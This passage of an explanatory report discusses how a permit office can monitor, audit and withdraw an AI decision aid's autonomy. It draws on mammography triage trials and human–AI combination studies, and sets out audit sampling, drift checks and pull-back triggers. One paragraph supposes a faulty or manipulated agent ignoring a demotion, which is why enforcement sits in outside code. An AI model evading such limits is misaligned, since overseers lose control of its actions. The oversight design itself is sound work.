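Deferral also changes the mix of cases that people see. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three methods on chest X-rays, where the rarer diagnosis made up 3.2% of the training images. When the methods deferred 10% of all scans, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the rare ones. If the permit office's aid did the same with refusals, officers would get 100 files containing perhaps 22 refusals, when they are used to five in 100. (The aid would also decide the other 28 refusals itself, unless a written rule prevented it.)

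Pesenti and colleagues tested whether a lopsided queue affects people by having 226 participants sort 150 images of galaxies into two types. Those whose images were mostly of one type made more mistakes on that type than people with an even mix, whichever type it was. An exploratory analysis suggested that they had expected more variety and began to doubt a long run of identical answers. The participants weren't experts, so the effect on officers may be smaller. Still, an officer who has correctly refused nine applications in a row might doubt herself and wrongly approve the tenth. The office could tell officers what mix to expect, or add some ordinary renewals to their queue. Adding renewals would also let the office regularly compare officers' decisions on them with the aid's.

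### Dividing cases or reviewing them together

The evidence suggests that the officer and the aid often fail to catch each other's mistakes in joint review, even though the chance to do so is its appeal. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' g = −0.23, with the whole 95% confidence interval below zero).

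A combination of person and AI can fail to beat the better of the two and still beat people working without AI, which may be what matters to an office that would never let the AI decide alone. Results also varied widely around the average. MIT Sloan reports that combinations did better in creative work than in decisions, and that they did better than either party alone where people outperformed the AI to begin with. Vaccaro's explanation is that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to rely on the AI. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before the current generation of models. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that combinations improve when people can learn, for example from feedback on their decisions, but permit officers rarely get such feedback.

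Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion about radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. In their experiment, an AI's predictions did not consistently improve radiologists' diagnoses of chest X-rays, whereas information about the patient's history did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own opinions. They also treated the two as independent, even though both were based on the same image. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, unless radiologists stop making these errors, it's usually best to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI alone.

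Their radiologists underused the AI, while those in the mammography experiment described earlier made errors by following it. These results are compatible because both groups had trouble telling when the AI was right. But the recommendation to divide cases comes from a calculation based on how radiologists behaved in an experiment, and better training might change that behaviour. Vaccaro also considers division promising, but her meta-analysis did not test it. She suggests that a well-calibrated AI should handle the medical images it is confident about and pass the uncertain ones to a person.

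A retrospective test on mammograms supports the idea, as AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* reports. In the divided version, the AI cleared scans it considered normal and radiologists read the rest with its help:

| | Cancers detected | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Average radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Cases divided | 89.8% | 94.4% |

The AI alone was worse than the radiologists on both measures, but dividing the cases between them did better than either alone. This can happen when the AI's mistakes are mostly in the scans it is unsure about. The test used old scans, so it couldn't show how radiologists would behave once the easy cases were removed from their queue.

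Whether the permit office should let the aid decide alone depends on what an extra check achieves. Above the 90% threshold, the aid makes eight mistakes in 750 files. Officers would need about 112 hours to review all 750 at nine minutes each. If they caught half of the mistakes, they would prevent four wrong decisions, which is 28 hours of work for each. They would probably prevent more by spending some of those hours on the 250 difficult files.

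### Breast screening

MASAI, the Swedish trial described earlier, used a cautious version of this division. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that one radiologist read the scans the software scored as low-risk, and the usual two read the high-risk scans. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI found 29% more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading by 44%. The interval-cancer rates given earlier correspond to 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the group without AI. Gommers and colleagues report that screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and that specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

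These are good results, but the rise in detection needs careful interpretation. Based on the percentages, screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. That is 76 more at screening but only 11 fewer between screenings, and the drop of 11 could be due to chance. Radiologists may find many of the remaining 65 or so in the group without AI at the next round, when some will have grown. Others may never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. The trial's results so far can't show how many are of each kind.

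A radiologist read every scan, so the design could cut the reading by at most half, and it came close to that limit. Cutting more would require letting the AI clear some scans alone.

#### Has AI cleared scans alone?

A trial of 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain, comes closest. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto, on the trade site AuntMinnie) describes a strategy in which the AI classed low-risk scans as normal with no radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. It cut the reading workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but it also raised the share of women called back for tests from 4.8% to 5.5%.

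However, no woman depended on the AI's clearance, because every exam also went through standard double reading, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, a page from the software's maker, ScreenPoint Medical. In the permit office's terms, the autonomous part of the strategy ran in shadow. This was a sensible test and provides good evidence about the AI's answers, but nobody has yet seen what happens to a screening programme that relies on them.

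An earlier Córdoba study, *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, shows why the idea is attractive. The AI classed 7,917 of 11,998 exams as low-risk, and those contained only one of the 108 cancers that screening found. But the radiologists had the AI's support as they read, so they may have looked less closely at exams it rated low-risk, and any cancer that both missed would not be among the 108.

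*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a less favorable result from an analysis of 30,724 older exams from Norway. AI triage could have cut human reading by about 70%, but it would have missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had detected.

The next large trial, the UK's EDITH, is registered as *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (ISRCTN, 2025) and plans to include 660,000 women. One group will have AI triage like MASAI's, and at least one person will read every image. The trial will accept no more than two additional recalls per 1,000 women. Recalls rose by seven per 1,000 in Córdoba, so the strategy used there would probably fail that test.

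The Córdoba researchers say clinics must have automated checks of image quality and continuous surveillance of the AI's performance in place before they switch it on, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*.

### Noticing when the aid gets worse

Surveillance usually starts with random audits, which often miss rare mistakes. Suppose the aid decides 1,000 renewals a month and gets five gravely wrong, for instance by approving tables that block a wheelchair ramp. An officer audits a random 10%. Each of the five files has a 90% chance of being left out of her sample, so the chance that all five are left out is 0.9^5, or 59%, and the chance that she draws at least one is 41%. If she also overlooks half of the mistakes she reads, her chance of finding at least one falls to 23%.

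To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one such mistake within the month, she would need to audit 45% of the files. If she audited 10%, it would take about six months to have the same chance, and the aid would have made 30 of these mistakes by then.

The officer is much more likely to find a mistake if she concentrates her audits where mistakes are likely. Suppose four of the five mistakes are among the 100 renewals with a ramp nearby. If she spends 60 of her 100 audits on those and 40 on the other 900 files, her chance of drawing at least one mistake rises to about 98%. She still has to audit some of the other files, because otherwise she would find only the kinds of mistake she already expects. To estimate the overall error rate, she has to weight the audited files, counting each ramp file as 100 / 60, or about 1.7, and each of the others as 900 / 40 = 22.5.

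Drift checks can show changes in the files or the answers without anyone knowing the right decision. If the aid normally escalates 250 files a month, chance will move that number by about 14 either way, so 300 escalations would be a clear sign that something has changed. But counting escalations doesn't catch errors the aid makes confidently. If an insurer switches its date format, for example, the aid may misread the dates without escalating any more files than usual. Besides rerunning its fixed test files, the office should therefore track the refusal rate, the expiry dates the aid extracts and each insurer's results. The date problem would show up within days as a sudden cluster of policies that seem to expire in March.

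Complaints are most useful as a starting point for a search. If a wheelchair user reports a blocked ramp, the analyst can review every approval near a ramp since the last clean audit and find other blocked ramps before anyone else complains.

### Deciding in advance when to pull back

When an audit turns up four mistakes instead of one, there will always be somebody who thinks it was a bad month. The office avoids that argument by choosing its triggers before launch. Suppose the aid decides 750 files a month with a 1.1% error rate, and the officer audits 100 of them at random. If the trigger returns the aid to retrospective review, the choice looks like this:

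| Pull back after | Chance of a false alarm in a normal month | Chance of reacting in the first month if errors rise to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 mistakes | 10% | 88% |
| 4 mistakes | 2.5% | 74% |
| 5 mistakes | 0.5% | 56% |

A false alarm adds about 97 officer hours, because officers check all 750 files for a month instead of 100. With a trigger of three mistakes, false alarms add an average of about ten hours a month. That is a modest amount of work for noticing a real deterioration early, so the office should probably choose the strictest of these triggers. It also needs a separate trigger for grave errors, and a single blocked ramp might be enough to set it off.

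Lowering an aid's autonomy should be easier than raising it. In *The Agentic Company OS*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) propose that a simple program may lower an agent's level of autonomy after a severe failure, but only a person may raise it. Each skill has its own level, as in the Digital Apprentice framework, which also lowers autonomy automatically. A failure in a case about a blocked ramp therefore needn't stop the aid from checking fee accounts.

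They also place the enforcement outside the model. Fixed code checks the agent's current level whenever it tries to act, so a faulty or manipulated agent can't ignore a demotion. Nobody has tested the design their paper argues for, but this part is ordinary good engineering. In the permit office, the program that sends letters should check the register before sending each one, because recording a demotion only in a memo wouldn't stop the program.

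Once the aid has stopped, the office has to correct any wrong decisions already made. That requires a log of which version decided each file and at what threshold. If the fault could have begun at any time since last month's audit, officers may have to recheck 750 files, which would take about 112 hours. The aid can then start earning back its permission to decide alone, using new files.

### When the supplier replaces the model

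An office should not give a new model the old one's permission to decide cases alone, even if the new model is better, partly because the old confidence threshold may not suit it. Suppose the new model makes 35 mistakes in 1,000 files instead of 50, but gives higher confidence scores. It scores 930 files above 90% and gets 20 of those wrong. At the old threshold, the office would send out 20 unreviewed mistakes a month instead of eight, and the error rate of 2.2% would exceed its limit. The new model may still be the better choice at a threshold of 97%.

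The office can compare the two models with fairly little work by running the new one in shadow while the old one keeps working. If they give the same answer on 960 of 1,000 files, the adjudicator needs to read only the other 40, which takes eight hours. She can then find the new threshold by running the new model on the files she has already adjudicated.

This only works if the old and new models overlap. If the supplier withdraws the old model on the day it launches the new one, the office has an aid with no record. The contract should require several months' notice before the supplier withdraws a model, and if the supplier won't agree, the office must be ready to do the work itself.

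### Keeping the ability to take cases back

At the 90% threshold, officers spend 50 hours a month on escalated files and 15 on audits. Without the aid, the office needs 200 hours. If it has cut staff time to 65 hours, switching the aid off creates a backlog of 675 renewals in the first month. The head of licensing will know this, so she'll be tempted to explain away a trigger when it goes off.

The office therefore has to include spare capacity in the aid's cost. It could move experienced officers to inspections instead of dismissing them, provided they return when needed. It could also automatically extend existing permits for a month during an outage. This would protect most café owners from the delay but let a few uninsured businesses keep trading.

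The officers must also still know how to handle ordinary files, and they may lose that skill if they see only escalated ones. This is another reason for the unaided days described earlier.

Larsen and Moghaddam recommend rehearsing a system's withdrawal before extending it to a second department. In their design, the company's original records stay authoritative, so staff can return to their previous tools the same day. The permit office could switch the aid off without warning for one day each quarter. Officers might then find that nobody has renewed the licence for the old case software, or that the insurers' phone numbers are stored only in the aid's instructions.
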